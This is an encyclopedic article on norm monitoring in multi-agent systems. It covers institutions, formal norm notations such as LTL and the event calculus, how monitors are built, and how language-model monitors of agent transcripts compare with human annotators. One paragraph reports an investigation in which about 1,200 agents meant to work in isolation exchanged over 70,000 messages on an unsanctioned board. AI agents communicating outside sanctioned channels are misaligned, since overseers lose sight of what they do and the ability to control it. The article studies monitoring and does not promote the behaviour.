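# Norm monitoring in multi-agent systems: detecting violations with rules and with language models

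## What norm monitoring is

Norm monitoring is checking whether agents that share an environment have broken its rules. An agent is a program or a person that chooses its own actions. A multi-agent system is an environment in which several agents, such as firms in a supply chain or bidders in an online auction, pursue their own goals. A norm is a rule about what agents must do (an obligation) or must not do (a prohibition), and agents are able to break it. The agents or software that state the norms, monitor them and respond to violations make up the environment's institution. Researchers on normative multi-agent systems, a branch of AI that borrows much from law and sociology, have worked on norm monitoring since the 2000s, at first with logical rules and since 2024 also with large language models.

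A railway has all of these parts. The passengers are agents, the ban on riding without a ticket is a norm, and the railway company with its staff is the institution. The company can make violations impossible, which is called regimentation. The opening chapter of *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2013), edited by Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, gives the example of a fenced platform with a door that opens only for a valid ticket. The company can instead leave the platform open and send inspectors through the trains. It needs inspectors only because passengers can then ride without a ticket. The inspectors are monitoring when they ask to see tickets and enforcing the norm when they fine a passenger who has none.

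Usage varies on whether monitoring is separate from enforcement. *Institutional AI* (2026), a study of collusion among language-model firms in simulated markets, counts monitoring as part of enforcement. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) calls enforcement "regulated" where agents can break the norm and face consequences, and "regimented" where they cannot break it. Still, it is useful to separate detection from response, as Criado and Such (2015) do in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*. Their monitor's task ends when it finds a violation, and they assume that a sanction follows. Either step can fail on its own, as when an inspector overlooks a fare dodger or a company lets off one whom the inspector caught. Responses also need some monitoring. *Governing Governance* (2017), a dissertation on the design of institutions, gives the example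 of a train passenger who refuses to pay the fine. The guard should then throw the passenger off the train, but only if someone has noticed the refusal can this happen.

### Why an institution has to monitor

Fences work badly for obligations, so monitoring is still needed. A fence can keep a passenger off a train, but nothing comparable can make an autonomous agent act, because the agent decides for itself what to do. The opening chapter of the volume by Andrighetto and colleagues concludes that an institution must mostly rely on incentives and deterrents to enforce obligations. For example, a seller ships goods only to buyers who pay, so someone must check whether the payment arrived.

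Prohibitions are easier to build into an environment, though *Governing Governance* lists two drawbacks to doing so. Regimentation assumes that the institution can program the agents or put up a barrier, which is often false. It also leaves no room for exceptions, such as a driver who must break the speed limit in an emergency. The first drawback is smaller in software, where a platform can disable almost any button. In *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that the ease of constraining people online tempts designers to replace norms with constraints, which undermines people's basic rights. They add that a violation can be a sign that a norm is bad or that nobody made it known, and a perfectly regimented system never produces that sign. Their argument is conceptual, with no experiment to support it. The concern about rights does not obviously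 apply to an environment that contains only programs, but the point about what violations can reveal applies there just as well.

An institution cannot prevent some norm violations and chooses not to prevent others, so it has to monitor for them. In many cases it can observe only outward behaviour, such as messages, payments and movements. In an open system, which agents from different owners can join, the institution has no access to the agents' code or reasons.

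An engineer who has a formal description of a program can check it before it runs. Model checking, for example, works through the behaviours that the program could show and establishes whether any of them breaks the rule. A successful check covers every possible run of the described system. A monitor instead examines the trace of one actual run (the recorded sequence of events or states), and its answer covers only that run. Monitoring is therefore weaker, but it is the remaining option when nobody has the description, as in open systems, or when checking the program would take too much computation. A designer who has the code can use both.

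### Four questions about a monitor

*Monitoring norms* (Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith, 2018) surveys norm monitoring across the social sciences and computer science. It groups the choices under four questions: what monitoring is and why it is done, what is monitored, who monitors, and how.

Without monitoring, violations could go unnoticed and get no response. Monitoring also influences people who never break the rules. In their museum example, the rule against touching the exhibits depends on visitors believing that touching has consequences, and few would believe this if they thought no one was watching.

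A monitor's input depends on its access to the agents. If the institution can inspect an agent's internal state, it can check norms about the agent's reasoning. Otherwise it can check only visible conduct. The input can be actions ("she boarded") or states ("she is on the train and has no ticket"). Dastani and colleagues note that work on agents has mostly dealt with states, perhaps because recognising an action is harder than sensing a condition. The input may also be at a lower level than the norm. For example, a surveillance camera delivers frames in which someone walks, stops or moves abruptly, while the norm concerns longer, higher-level behaviour such as leaving a bag unattended. The monitor then needs a step that infers this behaviour from the frames, and if that step fails, it will give wrong answers even if its logic is flawless.

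An institution can assign monitoring to a separate component, to several components that share their observations, or to the agents themselves. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2016) argues that a separate monitor is a significant overhead in a large system, so it leaves monitoring to the agents and pays them in tokens for the violations they detect. Payment is needed because watching others takes effort and an agent's own goals may give it a reason to ignore violations.

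The question of how to monitor covers whether the monitor sits inside or outside the system it watches, how much of that system it sees, and in what formal language the norm is written. Even a monitor that sees all the relevant facts can fail if checking the norm takes too much computation. According to the survey, as of 2018 most architectures for normative multi-agent systems treated the monitor as an abstract facility that few people had built. Well-known platforms for running institutions in software, such as AMELI, often had no concrete monitor and often no well-defined logic for one. *Institutional AI* still describes norm monitoring as a persistent technical bottleneck.

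### Issued norms and social norms

Many norms, unlike the train ticket rule, have no author. The opening chapter of the volume by Andrighetto and colleagues adopts a distinction from the philosophers Tuomela and Bonnevier-Tuomela between norms that an authority creates on behalf of a group, such as a legislature or platform operator, and social norms. Social norms rest on the members' mutual beliefs about how to handle a situation. One might concern how much work colleagues in an office expect of each other. Nobody has written the amount down, but people who do much more or much less draw criticism.

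Issued norms and social norms call for different evidence. For an issued norm, the monitor has a text and needs a record of what the agent did and a reading of the text that fits the case. For a social norm, it must first establish that the norm exists, and regular behaviour is not enough to show this. Most commuters may stand at the same spot on the platform every morning out of habit, without anyone minding when one of them moves. The account that Dastani and colleagues take from the philosophical literature also requires enough members of the group to expect the others to conform and to believe that the others expect it of them, and the trace does not record these expectations.

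An outside observer has to infer social norms. *Norm violation in online communities* (2020), a study of comments on the programming site Stack Overflow, describes agents that infer norms from patterns in the actions of others. Savarimuthu, Ranathunga and Cranefield (2024), in *Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs*, suggest watching for sanctions instead. An agent that sees somebody being told off can infer which norm was broken. Sanctions seem to be better evidence because they distinguish a norm from a habit, but they are scarcer, and not every social norm comes with them. Because the norm is inferred, a monitor can have the facts right and the norm wrong, which cannot happen when it checks a ticket.

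(The survey also lists moral norms, which individuals hold themselves to, and rational norms such as the axioms of a logic. An outsider who sees only behaviour is poorly placed to monitor either.)

### Counting a monitor's mistakes

A verdict is the status a monitor assigns to a norm at a given moment: violated, satisfied, or not yet decided. For example, if a buyer has until Friday to pay and has not paid by Wednesday, the verdict that day is "not yet decided".

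The usual way to judge a monitor is to compare its verdicts with those of people who have read the same records. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) compares human annotators with a committee of three language models (Fable 5, GPT 5.6 Sol and Kimi K3). Both looked for policy violations in 30 sampled runs of the ClawsBench benchmark, and they agreed on 24 runs. The annotators found 5 violations, of which the committee found 1 and missed 4. The committee also flagged 2 runs in which the annotators found no violation.

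| | Annotators: violation | Annotators: no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Committee: violation | 1 | 2 |
| Committee: no violation | 4 | 23 |

Recall is the share of real violations that the monitor flags, here 1 of 5, or 20%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real violations, here 1 of 3. The false-alarm rate is the share of compliant cases that the monitor wrongly flags, here 2 of 25, or 8%. The base rate is the share of all examined cases that are real violations, here 5 of 30, or about 17%.

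The committee agreed with the annotators on 24 of 30 runs, which means little because a monitor that never flagged anything would have agreed with them on 25. Kappa corrects for chance agreement. It divides the agreement above chance by the largest possible agreement above chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The annotators flagged 5 runs and the committee flagged 3. If both had flagged runs at random at those rates, they would have agreed on 23 on average, so kappa is (24 − 23) / (30 − 23), or 0.14.

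The two human annotators agreed on 27 of the 30 runs before they settled their differences, with a kappa of 0.52, so some of these cases were hard for people too. The sample also contained only five violations, and detecting one more would have doubled the committee's recall.

The committee's errors were mostly missed violations. *PROBE* (2026), a paper on auditing whether tool-using agents comply with policies, reports the opposite problem with a language-model judge, which flagged 159 of 207 cases that people had also labelled. The judge's precision, the share of its flags that were correct, was 18% on one policy and 0% on another, which the paper ranks as critical. A judge that flags nearly everything will almost always have high recall, so recall is close to useless without precision or a false-alarm rate.

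A monitor's precision depends on the base rate of violations. Suppose a monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. If 20% of 10,000 cases are violations, it catches 1,800 violations and raises 400 false alarms, for a precision of 82%. If only 1% are violations, it catches 90 and raises 495 false alarms, and its precision drops to 15%. Testing a monitor on data with many violations therefore overstates the precision it will have where violations are rare.

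### Why language models came in

People mostly state norms in ordinary language, as Savarimuthu and colleagues point out about systems that mix people and software. They add that norms can be too nuanced for formal notation to capture easily. For example, "Do not post toxic content" is clear to most readers, but no single event in a log corresponds to breaking it. Formal notations have also multiplied without any becoming standard, which makes it hard for one group to use another's advances, according to *Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems using Large Language Models* (He, Ranathunga and colleagues, 2024). That paper was the first to test language models on event sequences of the kind an agent perceives. A language model can work with a norm in its original wording, without a formal notation.

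Many agents are now language models, which act by producing text, and *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) describes a revival of older institutional approaches to governing them. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) treats a violation as a property of an agent's transcript. Its formal set-up assumes an oracle, a function that returns 1 for a transcript that violates the norms and 0 otherwise. No one has such an oracle, and a model that can read transcripts is a natural substitute. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) calls models that handle text and images "ideal candidates" for assessing adherence to norms. That description is too favorable, given that a committee found only one violation in five.

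The volume of agent communication can also make monitoring difficult. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside inquiry into a hacking incident at OpenAI, reports that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation sent more than 70,000 messages and files over an unsanctioned message board. The investigators had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

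## Writing a norm so that a violation can be recognised

A monitor can apply a norm only if its wording specifies what would break it. "Sellers should be fair about money" is too vague, because two people with the same records could disagree about whether a seller had broken it. A checkable norm has up to seven parts: the agents it binds, its type (obligation or prohibition), the trigger that puts it in force, its content (what the agents must or must not do), a deadline, an expiry condition that ends it, and a sanction for breaking it. He et al. find all of these except the bound agents and the deadline among the components of earlier models of norms.

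Consider a marketplace in which software agents buy, sell and supervise. It has three norms:

- N1: A seller must not pay a refund above 500 before a supervisor approves it.
- N2: A buyer must pay an accepted invoice within three steps.
- N3: A seller must answer complaints courteously.

One event happens at each step, and the trace of one run contains six.

| Step | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | The buyer accepts an invoice |
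| 2 | The buyer complains about an earlier order |
| 3 | The seller pays a refund of 620 for the earlier order |
| 4 | The supervisor approves the refund |
| 5 | The seller sends a curt reply to the complaint |
| 6 | The buyer pays the invoice |

The seller breaks N1 at step 3, because the approval comes one step too late. The buyer had to pay at step 2, 3 or 4, so the buyer breaks N2 when step 4 ends without payment. Paying at step 6 does not undo the violation. N3 needs judgement, since people may disagree about whether a curt reply is discourteous.

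Sorting the three norms into their parts shows how much the wording leaves open.

| Part | N1 | N2 | N3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binds | Sellers | Buyers | Sellers |
| Type | Prohibition | Obligation | Obligation |
| Trigger | A refund above 500 is pending | The buyer accepts an invoice | A complaint arrives |
| Content | Paying the refund | Paying the invoice | Replying courteously |
| Deadline | None | Three steps after acceptance | Not stated |
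| Expiry | The supervisor approves | Not stated | Not stated |
| Sanction | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

A monitor doesn't need the sanction to detect a violation, because the sanction matters only afterwards. The missing expiry in N2 is a bigger problem, because it leaves open whether the buyer still owes the money after step 4. *Norm Specification and Verification in Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2018) describes a common convention in which a triggered norm stays in force until someone obeys or violates it, and then lapses unless the trigger occurs again. Under that convention, N2 no longer requires the buyer to pay after step 4. A designer who still wants the buyer to pay has to add a norm that comes into force when the buyer breaks N2, which logicians call a contrary-to-duty norm. For example, a customer must pay an invoice within 7 days, failing that with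 5% interest within 15 days, and failing that with 10% interest within a month.

Alechina and colleagues also give a compact form for norms, consisting of a trigger, a content, a deadline and a sanction. An agent violates an obligation if the deadline arrives before the content becomes true, and violates a prohibition if the content becomes true before the deadline. The deadline of a prohibition is therefore the point at which it expires. N1 fits this form if the supervisor's approval is the deadline.

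### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about the order of events. Its formulas combine simple facts, each true or false at every step, using ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (implies). LTL also has operators that refer to later steps.

| Operator | Name | Meaning at the current step |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | next | φ holds at the next step |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every step before that |
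| F φ | eventually | φ holds now or at some later step |
| G φ | always | φ holds now and at every later step |

Only the operators X and U are basic. F φ is short for "true U φ", and G φ is short for ¬F¬φ, since φ always holds if it never fails. For example, in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) write "always stop at red lights" as G (red_light → stop).

N2 becomes:

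G (accepted → (X paid ∨ X X paid ∨ X X X paid))

The formula requires that whenever the buyer accepts an invoice, payment follows one, two or three steps later. In the example, *accepted* is true at step 1 and *paid* is false at steps 2, 3 and 4, so the formula is false.

For N1, let *refund* mean that the seller pays the refund above 500 and *approved* mean that the supervisor approves it. The obvious translation is ¬refund U approved, but it is too strong. "Until" requires its second part to happen at some point, so the formula would be false whenever the supervisor rejected a refund, even if the seller then never paid it. The norm needs a second way to comply:

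(¬refund U approved) ∨ G ¬refund

Either no refund goes out before the approval, or no refund ever goes out. The payment at step 3 rules out both.

These formulas cover one refund and one invoice. If the buyer accepts two invoices, a single *paid* fact could count as payment for both, so each invoice needs its own facts and its own copy of the formula. Other notations have this problem too. A chapter on computational models in the volume by Andrighetto and colleagues describes a contract language, CL, in which it is easy to state that a borrower must return a book, but matching several borrowed books to their returns takes a much more complicated formula.

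N3 is harder because the English sentence has two readings, and whoever writes the formula has to choose between them. It could mean that every complaint must get a courteous reply, written G (complaint → F courteous_reply), or only that any reply must be courteous, written G (reply → courteous). Even if everyone agrees that the reply at step 5 was rude, the seller has broken N3 only on the second reading. On the first, a courteous reply could still follow.

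A labeller, rather than either formula, decides whether a reply is courteous. This component turns raw text or actions into the yes-or-no facts in a formula. Alamdari and colleagues give the example of a customer-service agent that must "warmly greet" each customer. The logic can check that the greeting comes before anything else, but it relies on the labeller to recognise whether the greeting is warm.

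### Verdicts on an unfinished trace

The standard definition of LTL evaluates a formula on an infinite sequence of steps, but a monitor has only the steps so far. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, therefore use three truth values: true, false and inconclusive. For norms, these correspond to the verdicts "satisfied", "violated" and "not yet decided":

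- The verdict is "satisfied" if every possible continuation of the trace makes the formula true.
- The verdict is "violated" if no possible continuation makes it true.
- In all other cases the verdict is "not yet decided".

After steps 1 and 2 of the example, both N1 and N2 are undecided. N1 becomes violated at step 3 and N2 at step 4, and both verdicts are final because no later event can make either formula true. If the supervisor had approved the refund at step 2, N1 would have been satisfied from then on. N2 can never be satisfied on a finite trace, because the buyer could always accept another invoice and leave it unpaid. A monitor of N2 can therefore report only "violated" or "undecided".

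Dropping the deadline from N2 creates the opposite problem. The norm becomes G (accepted → F paid), or "an accepted invoice must eventually be paid". Any finite trace in which the buyer has not paid, however long, can be continued with a step in which the buyer pays, followed by steps in which nothing relevant happens. That continuation makes the formula true, so the verdict cannot be "violated". No monitor that uses these three verdicts can therefore detect a violation of this norm.

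It is easy to leave out the deadline because the sentence sounds like a real obligation without one. Alamdari and colleagues use almost the same norm to show how much the timing of events can vary, and point out that a payer complies whether they pay at once or months later. An auditor with a complete log can still count an unpaid invoice as a violation, but only by assuming that no payment will come after the log ends. The norm needs a deadline if the marketplace is still running, because a payment could still arrive.

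### From raw events to institutional facts

A log does not directly record the fact *approved* in N1. It might contain the message "OK, go ahead", sent from a certain account at a certain time. Whether this is an approval depends on the marketplace's rules about who can approve refunds and how.

Counts-as rules make that step explicit. They have the form "A counts as B in context C", which Alechina and colleagues take from the philosopher John Searle. A can be a brute fact, such as a message or a transfer of money, and B is an institutional fact, which exists only because of the institution's rules. A suitable rule for the marketplace might be that a message containing "OK" and a refund number counts as approval of that refund if a supervisor's account sent it.

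Suppose the supervisor had written "fine by me" in a chat with the seller before step 3. The seller complied with N1 if chat messages count as approvals, but broke it if only entries in the approval form count. The LTL formula is the same in both cases, so a dispute about the verdict would be a dispute about the counts-as rule.

The volume by Andrighetto and colleagues discusses a similar question, whether an email counts as placing an order in the way that a signed order form does. Even when a rule settles this, the chapter cautions against ignoring too early how the order arrived, because a higher-ranking norm might make email orders void above a certain amount. The monitor would then need to know both that there was an order and that it came by email.

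Counts-as rules can also express the norms themselves. "A is obligatory" then means that the absence of A counts as a violation. In an example from Alechina and colleagues, having an overdue library book counts as a violation, and another rule attaches a fine to it. Software applies the rules to the current facts and adds the results to those facts until nothing new follows. INSTAL, a framework for specifying institutions, applies the same idea to events. One set of rules translates raw events into institutional events, and another lists the lasting facts that each event starts or ends.

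### Conditional rules, temporal logic and the event calculus

He et al. name three main kinds of notation for norms: conditional rules, temporal logic, and languages for describing actions and their effects, such as the event calculus. All three can express N1 and N2, but some take more work than others.

A conditional rule for N1 would report a violation if a seller pays a refund above 500 and the record shows no approval. The rule can compare the amount with 500 directly, whereas LTL needs "above 500" to be turned into a yes-or-no fact first. Rules of this kind work best when a violation can be recognised from a single moment, as with a ban on more than eight people in a lift. They become clumsy when a violation depends on earlier events. N2 would need separate rules to start a counter when the buyer accepts an invoice, advance it, stop it on payment, and report a violation when it runs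 out.

In the event calculus, events start and end fluents, which are conditions that last over time. For N2, accepting invoice 17 starts the fluent "the buyer owes payment for invoice 17", and paying invoice 17 ends it. The buyer breaks the norm if the fluent still holds when the deadline passes. In the example, the fluent starts at step 1 and ends at step 6, so it still holds when step 4 closes. The invoice number is a variable, so the same formulas cover any number of open invoices, and the deadline can be a date instead of a number of steps. But the designer has to list every event that can start or end each fluent. If the list omits invoice cancellations, the monitor will report buyers who owe nothing.

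| Notation | Easy to express | Awkward to express |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional rules | Limits and amounts at a single moment | Order and deadlines, which need stored facts and counters |
| LTL | Order of events: before, until, never again | Amounts, calendar dates, many similar cases at once |
| Event calculus | Debts, permissions and other lasting conditions; dates; many cases at once | Long patterns of events, which need additional fluents |

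None of these limits is absolute. The timed version of LTL in the paper by Bauer and colleagues covers real-time deadlines. Alechina and colleagues translate their norms with triggers and deadlines into a version of LTL with past operators. Their formula for a violated obligation is true at a step if the deadline arrives at that step, the required content does not hold then, and the trigger occurred earlier with neither the deadline nor the content in between. This formula suits a monitor because it depends only on what has already happened.

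### How a formalisation goes wrong

A monitor can apply a formula correctly and still give wrong verdicts because the formula does not match the norm. Exceptions often cause this mismatch. Alechina and colleagues discuss a set of privacy norms that forbids collecting personal information without a court's authorisation, but excuses the collection if the information is destroyed before it is accessed. Collecting medical information is also forbidden unless collecting personal information is permitted. An earlier critique of temporal logic had translated "permitted" as "will eventually happen". Suppose an agent collects both kinds of information without authorisation and later destroys the personal information. All of the critique's formulas are true in this case, even though the agent has broken the norm on medical information.

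The critique concluded that temporal logic is unsuitable for real norms, but Alechina and colleagues attribute the problem to how the norm was translated. They argue that a permission is an exception to a prohibition and belongs inside the formula for that prohibition. It should not be read as a prediction that someone will use it. The norm on medical information then becomes G (¬authorised → ¬medical), which the agent's conduct violates. They are right about this example, but one repaired example does not show that every real norm has a good translation.

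Their own version excuses unauthorised collection of personal information if the agent "eventually" destroys the information. As with the invoice that must eventually be paid, a monitor can never report a violation, because the agent might still comply later. They partly acknowledge this problem, noting that a real norm would set a time limit.

Other errors of time scope are harder to spot. Without the G at the front, the formula for N2 would apply only to the first step of the trace. It would still give the right verdict on the example, where the buyer accepts the invoice at step 1, but it would not cover any later invoice. Counting time in steps is also risky. Three steps might be a reasonable time to pay in a quiet marketplace but could pass in under a second in a busy one, so a norm that means three days should use dates.

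Vague terms cause problems that no choice of operators can fix. The volume by Andrighetto and colleagues gives the example of Tom being obliged to pay Mary $1000 "in order to advance Mary's interests". If Mary would spend the money on cigarettes, it is unclear whether paying her advances her interests, who decides this, and whether Tom may refuse to pay. A designer can replace a vague term with a precise one, for instance by defining a courteous reply as one that opens with a greeting and contains no insults. This makes the monitor's verdicts consistent, but a curt reply such as "Dear customer, no." would count as courteous. For a norm like N3, it may be better to leave the term vague and have a person or a language model judge each case.

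### One notation or several

He et al. (2024) complain that there is no standard notation. Besides the three main kinds, they point to many notations each made for a single domain. Work on separate languages has continued since then. For example, *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (2025) is about one such language, eFLINT.

The 2013 chapter in the volume by Andrighetto and colleagues argued for using several notations. A language that can express more is usually harder to compute with, and one that is concise for one field may be clumsy for another. Trade contracts need some arithmetic, for example, while finding conflicts in criminal law requires ways to express intention. The chapter calls a single language for every purpose utopian and instead proposes a common mathematical basis for comparing languages. It suggests traces,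 or courses of events, as a natural basis, because a legal concept is clear once it separates legal traces from illegal ones.

This proposal answers much of the complaint. If two notations both define violations on traces, a designer can write N1 in LTL and N2 in the event calculus, run both on the same log and compare the verdicts. The proposal helps norm writers less, since they still need to learn a notation or rely on software that translates ordinary language into logic. According to the chapter, such tools tend to require very specialised skills, which legislators mostly lack, and will probably be useful for now only where technicians and legislators work side by side.

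## Building a rule-based monitor

A rule-based monitor processes events one at a time and updates its verdict on each norm. Rereading the whole log after every event would get slower every day in a marketplace that runs for months, so the monitor should keep only the information about past events that it needs for later verdicts. Four methods are common, and they differ mainly in what they keep.

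### Forward-chaining rules

A forward-chaining system has a store of facts and a list of if-then rules. When an event arrives, the system finds the rules whose conditions hold, carries them out, and repeats this until no rule has anything left to do. Five rules cover N1 and N2:

1. If the supervisor approves a refund, store an approval for that refund.
2. If the seller pays a refund above 500 and the store holds no approval for it, report a violation of N1.
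3. If the buyer accepts an invoice, store a deadline for it three steps later.
4. If the buyer pays an invoice, delete its deadline.
5. If a step ends and a stored deadline has arrived, report a violation of N2 and delete the deadline.

In the six-event example, rule 3 stores a deadline of step 4 when the buyer accepts the invoice. Rule 2 reports the seller at step 3. At step 4, rule 1 stores the approval and rule 5 reports the buyer. The payment at step 6 changes nothing, because no deadline is left to delete.

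Rule 2 depends on a fact being absent, so the order of the rules matters. When an approval and a payment have the same timestamp in the log, the monitor records that the seller complied if rule 1 runs first, but that the seller broke N1 if rule 2 runs first. The designer has to choose the order, and the wording of the norm may not settle it.

### Transition networks

A transition network is a graph that tracks the status of one norm. It has five nodes: not triggered, in force, violated, not violated, and expired. When the norm's trigger occurs, the monitor makes a copy of the network for that case. It then updates the copy's status by following an arc to the next node whenever the condition on that arc becomes true.

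The buyer's acceptance at step 1 creates a copy of N2 and puts it in force. The copy immediately moves to "not violated", since the buyer still has time to pay. When step 4 ends without payment, the copy moves to "violated" and then to "expired", under the convention that a broken norm lapses.

At the end of step 4, the monitor can follow two arcs, because the norm is violated and expires at the same moment. If the monitor followed the expiry arc first, it would move from "not violated" to "expired" and record that the buyer had complied. It must therefore check the arcs to and from "violated" before the arcs to "expired". The condition on the last arc also gives a simple reason for each verdict (here, the buyer had not paid by the end of step 4).

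This design separates observers from monitors. An observer reports only whether a condition holds, such as whether money has reached an account. The monitor combines these reports into a verdict and reports any violation to a manager agent, which imposes the sanction. Each arc specifies which observer's report applies to it.

The separation is useful because the parties to a norm have reasons to misreport. If the seller's word counted as evidence of payment, the seller could get the buyer punished by not reporting a payment, while a buyer whose word counted could escape the sanction without paying. A bank has less to gain from either lie. The agents therefore need to agree in advance which facts count as compliance and whom they trust to report them. The observer could still lie, but the institution can impose norms on observers too, and monitor those.

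### The event calculus

Once the designer has listed which events start and end which fluents, an event-calculus monitor can work out which fluents hold at any moment from a list of timestamped events. A fluent holds if an earlier event started it and no event since then has ended it.

In *Run-time Verification of MSMAS Norms Using Event Calculus*, Elakehal, Montali and Padget also treat a norm's status as a fluent. Each time the trigger occurs, a new instance of the norm starts as "pending". One of their norms requires a system to enrol a user between 10 and 50 time units after collecting the user's data. Enrolment within this window changes the status to "satisfied", and earlier enrolment changes it to "violated". A separate rule changes the status to "violated" if the instance is still pending after the maximum delay.

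The deadline rule takes effect only when an event occurs after the deadline. If N2 were written this way, the instance would still be pending at step 4, and the seller's curt reply at step 5 would turn it into a violation. If nothing happened after step 4, the monitor would never report the buyer. A system with infrequent events therefore needs a clock that supplies regular ones.

The event calculus is well suited to disputes, because a monitor that keeps the dated events can check past states, such as whether the buyer owed money at step 2. If a record of a payment at step 3 arrives late, the monitor can correct the statuses by inserting the record and deriving them again.

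### LTL progression

After each event, progression rewrites an LTL formula into one that the rest of the trace must satisfy. The verdict is "satisfied" if the result is "true", "violated" if it is "false", and "not yet decided" otherwise.

In the rewriting rules below, φ′ stands for the result of rewriting φ.

| Formula | What remains after the current step |
|---|---|
| A simple fact | true if the fact holds at this step, false if it does not |
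| X φ | φ |
| φ U ψ | ψ′ ∨ (φ′ ∧ (φ U ψ)) |
| G φ | φ′ ∧ G φ |

The monitor rewrites "φ until ψ" to require that either ψ holds now, or φ holds now and "φ until ψ" holds from the next step. It rewrites "always φ" to require that φ holds now and "always φ" holds from the next step. For formulas built with ¬, ∧, ∨ and →, it rewrites each part separately and then simplifies the result, for example by shortening "true ∧ φ" to φ and "false ∧ φ" to false.

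N1 is (¬refund U approved) ∨ G ¬refund. Neither a refund nor an approval occurs at steps 1 and 2, so both halves of the formula stay unchanged. At step 3, *refund* is true and *approved* is false. The left half becomes false ∨ (false ∧ …), which is false, and the right half becomes false ∧ …, which is also false.

N2 is G (accepted → (X paid ∨ X X paid ∨ X X X paid)). At step 1, *accepted* is true, so the part after the arrow now applies, with one X removed from each option. The original formula also stays because of the G. Each further step without payment removes the nearest option, until none is left.

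| Step | Event | What remains of N1 | What remains of N2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The buyer accepts an invoice | (¬refund U approved) ∨ G ¬refund | N2 ∧ (paid ∨ X paid ∨ X X paid) |
| 2 | The buyer complains | (¬refund U approved) ∨ G ¬refund | N2 ∧ (paid ∨ X paid) |
| 3 | The seller pays the refund | false | N2 ∧ paid |
| 4 | The supervisor approves | false | false |
| 5 | The seller replies curtly | false | false |
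| 6 | The buyer pays | false | false |

Progression can miss a contradiction that does not show up in any single step. Suppose one norm requires the seller to eventually pay a certain refund, and another forbids the seller from ever paying it. Their conjunction is F refund ∧ G ¬refund, which no trace can satisfy, so the verdict should be "violated" from the start. But as long as the seller doesn't pay the refund, progression returns the same formula after every step and the verdict stays "not yet decided". To catch such cases, the monitor has to test after each event whether any continuation could still make the formula true. For LTL, all known methods for this test can take time exponential in the length of the formula.

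### Time and memory

| Method | Work for each event | What the monitor stores |
|---|---|---|
| Forward-chaining rules | Matching the rules against the stored facts | Every fact until a rule deletes it |
| Transition networks | Checking the arcs that leave the current node of each open copy | One node for each open copy, plus the arcs |
| Event calculus | Searching the log, or updating a stored list of current fluents | The whole log, or only the current fluents |
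| LTL progression | Rewriting the remaining formula | The remaining formula |

The running time of forward-chaining rules depends on how many facts each rule has to compare. A rule with two conditions that could each match any of 1,000 facts has a million pairs to try. An index by refund number reduces this to a single lookup. The five rules above never delete an approval, so memory use grows with every refund unless the designer adds a rule that deletes each approval after payment.

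Transition networks take little computation to run but can be large. If a norm can be met in ten alternative ways, each with two requirements, then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of failed requirements can violate it, and the network needs an arc for each.

If an event calculus monitor searches the full log after every event, its total work grows with the square of the log's length. Storing the current fluents avoids this, but answering questions about the past still requires the log.

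With progression, the memory needed doesn't depend on the length of the trace, provided the monitor simplifies the formula well. The remaining formula can still become exponentially longer than the original in the worst case, but N2 only ever takes five forms: the original, three versions with a payment outstanding, and "false". A designer can work these out in advance and store them in a table, which makes the monitor a transition network with five nodes. Long deadlines are the main problem for N2. A deadline of three days, at one step per second, would need 259,200 options in the formula, so monitors for such norms use a logic with explicit time limits.

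One tool for such a logic is MonPoly. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, measured its speed on logs of agents' actions. MonPoly processed between 52,000 and 179,000 events per second on a log with 357 entries, where startup took much of the time, and more than 400,000 per second on longer logs. It used between 8 and 14 MB of memory. Computing power is therefore unlikely to limit a monitor for norms of this kind.

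### Carrying on after a violation

Once progression has reached "false", it stays there, so the monitor described so far catches only the first violation of each norm. To catch later violations of N1, the monitor needs a separate copy of the formula for each refund, which it starts when the refund becomes pending and discards after the verdict. Restarting a single copy at the step after a violation would not work. The supervisor's approval at step 4 would make the new copy true, the monitor would retire it as satisfied, and it would then miss a second refund without approval.

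The monitor does not need to restart N2 after a violation, because the G operator keeps the original formula in the remainder. At step 4 the remainder is N2 ∧ false, so the monitor can report the violation, drop the false part and continue with N2. It should drop only that part. If the buyer had accepted a second invoice at step 3, the remainder would also contain the obligation to pay that invoice in the time left, and a complete restart would erase it.

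Some norms, such as driving on the left, require an agent to maintain a state. A driver can break this norm, correct the mistake and break it again on the same journey. A transition network handles this by moving between a "violated" node and a "not violated" node until the journey ends. The designer has to decide whether ten observations in a row of the driver on the wrong side are ten violations or one. They are one violation if the monitor counts only moves into the "violated" node.

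Elakehal and colleagues instead make "violated" permanent for each instance and rely on the next trigger to create a new instance. This works for N2, where every invoice is a new case, but not for the driver, who would remain in violation for the rest of the journey after a single lapse. They acknowledge that some applications may need a way to recover from a violation.

### Stepping in before the violation

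A monitor can sometimes detect that a violation is close. After step 3, the remainder of N2 is N2 ∧ paid, so the buyer will break the norm unless the next event is the payment. The monitor can send a reminder, but it cannot make the buyer pay. A violation of N1 can be prevented. When the seller asks to pay the refund at step 3, the approval is missing, so a platform that handles the payment can refuse the request.

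In *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead*, Alechina, Bulling and colleagues (2015) study when such refusals work. They define a guard as a function that takes the history so far and returns the next states the system may enter. A good guard prevents every violation, allows all compliant behaviour, and never halts the system by ruling out every next state.

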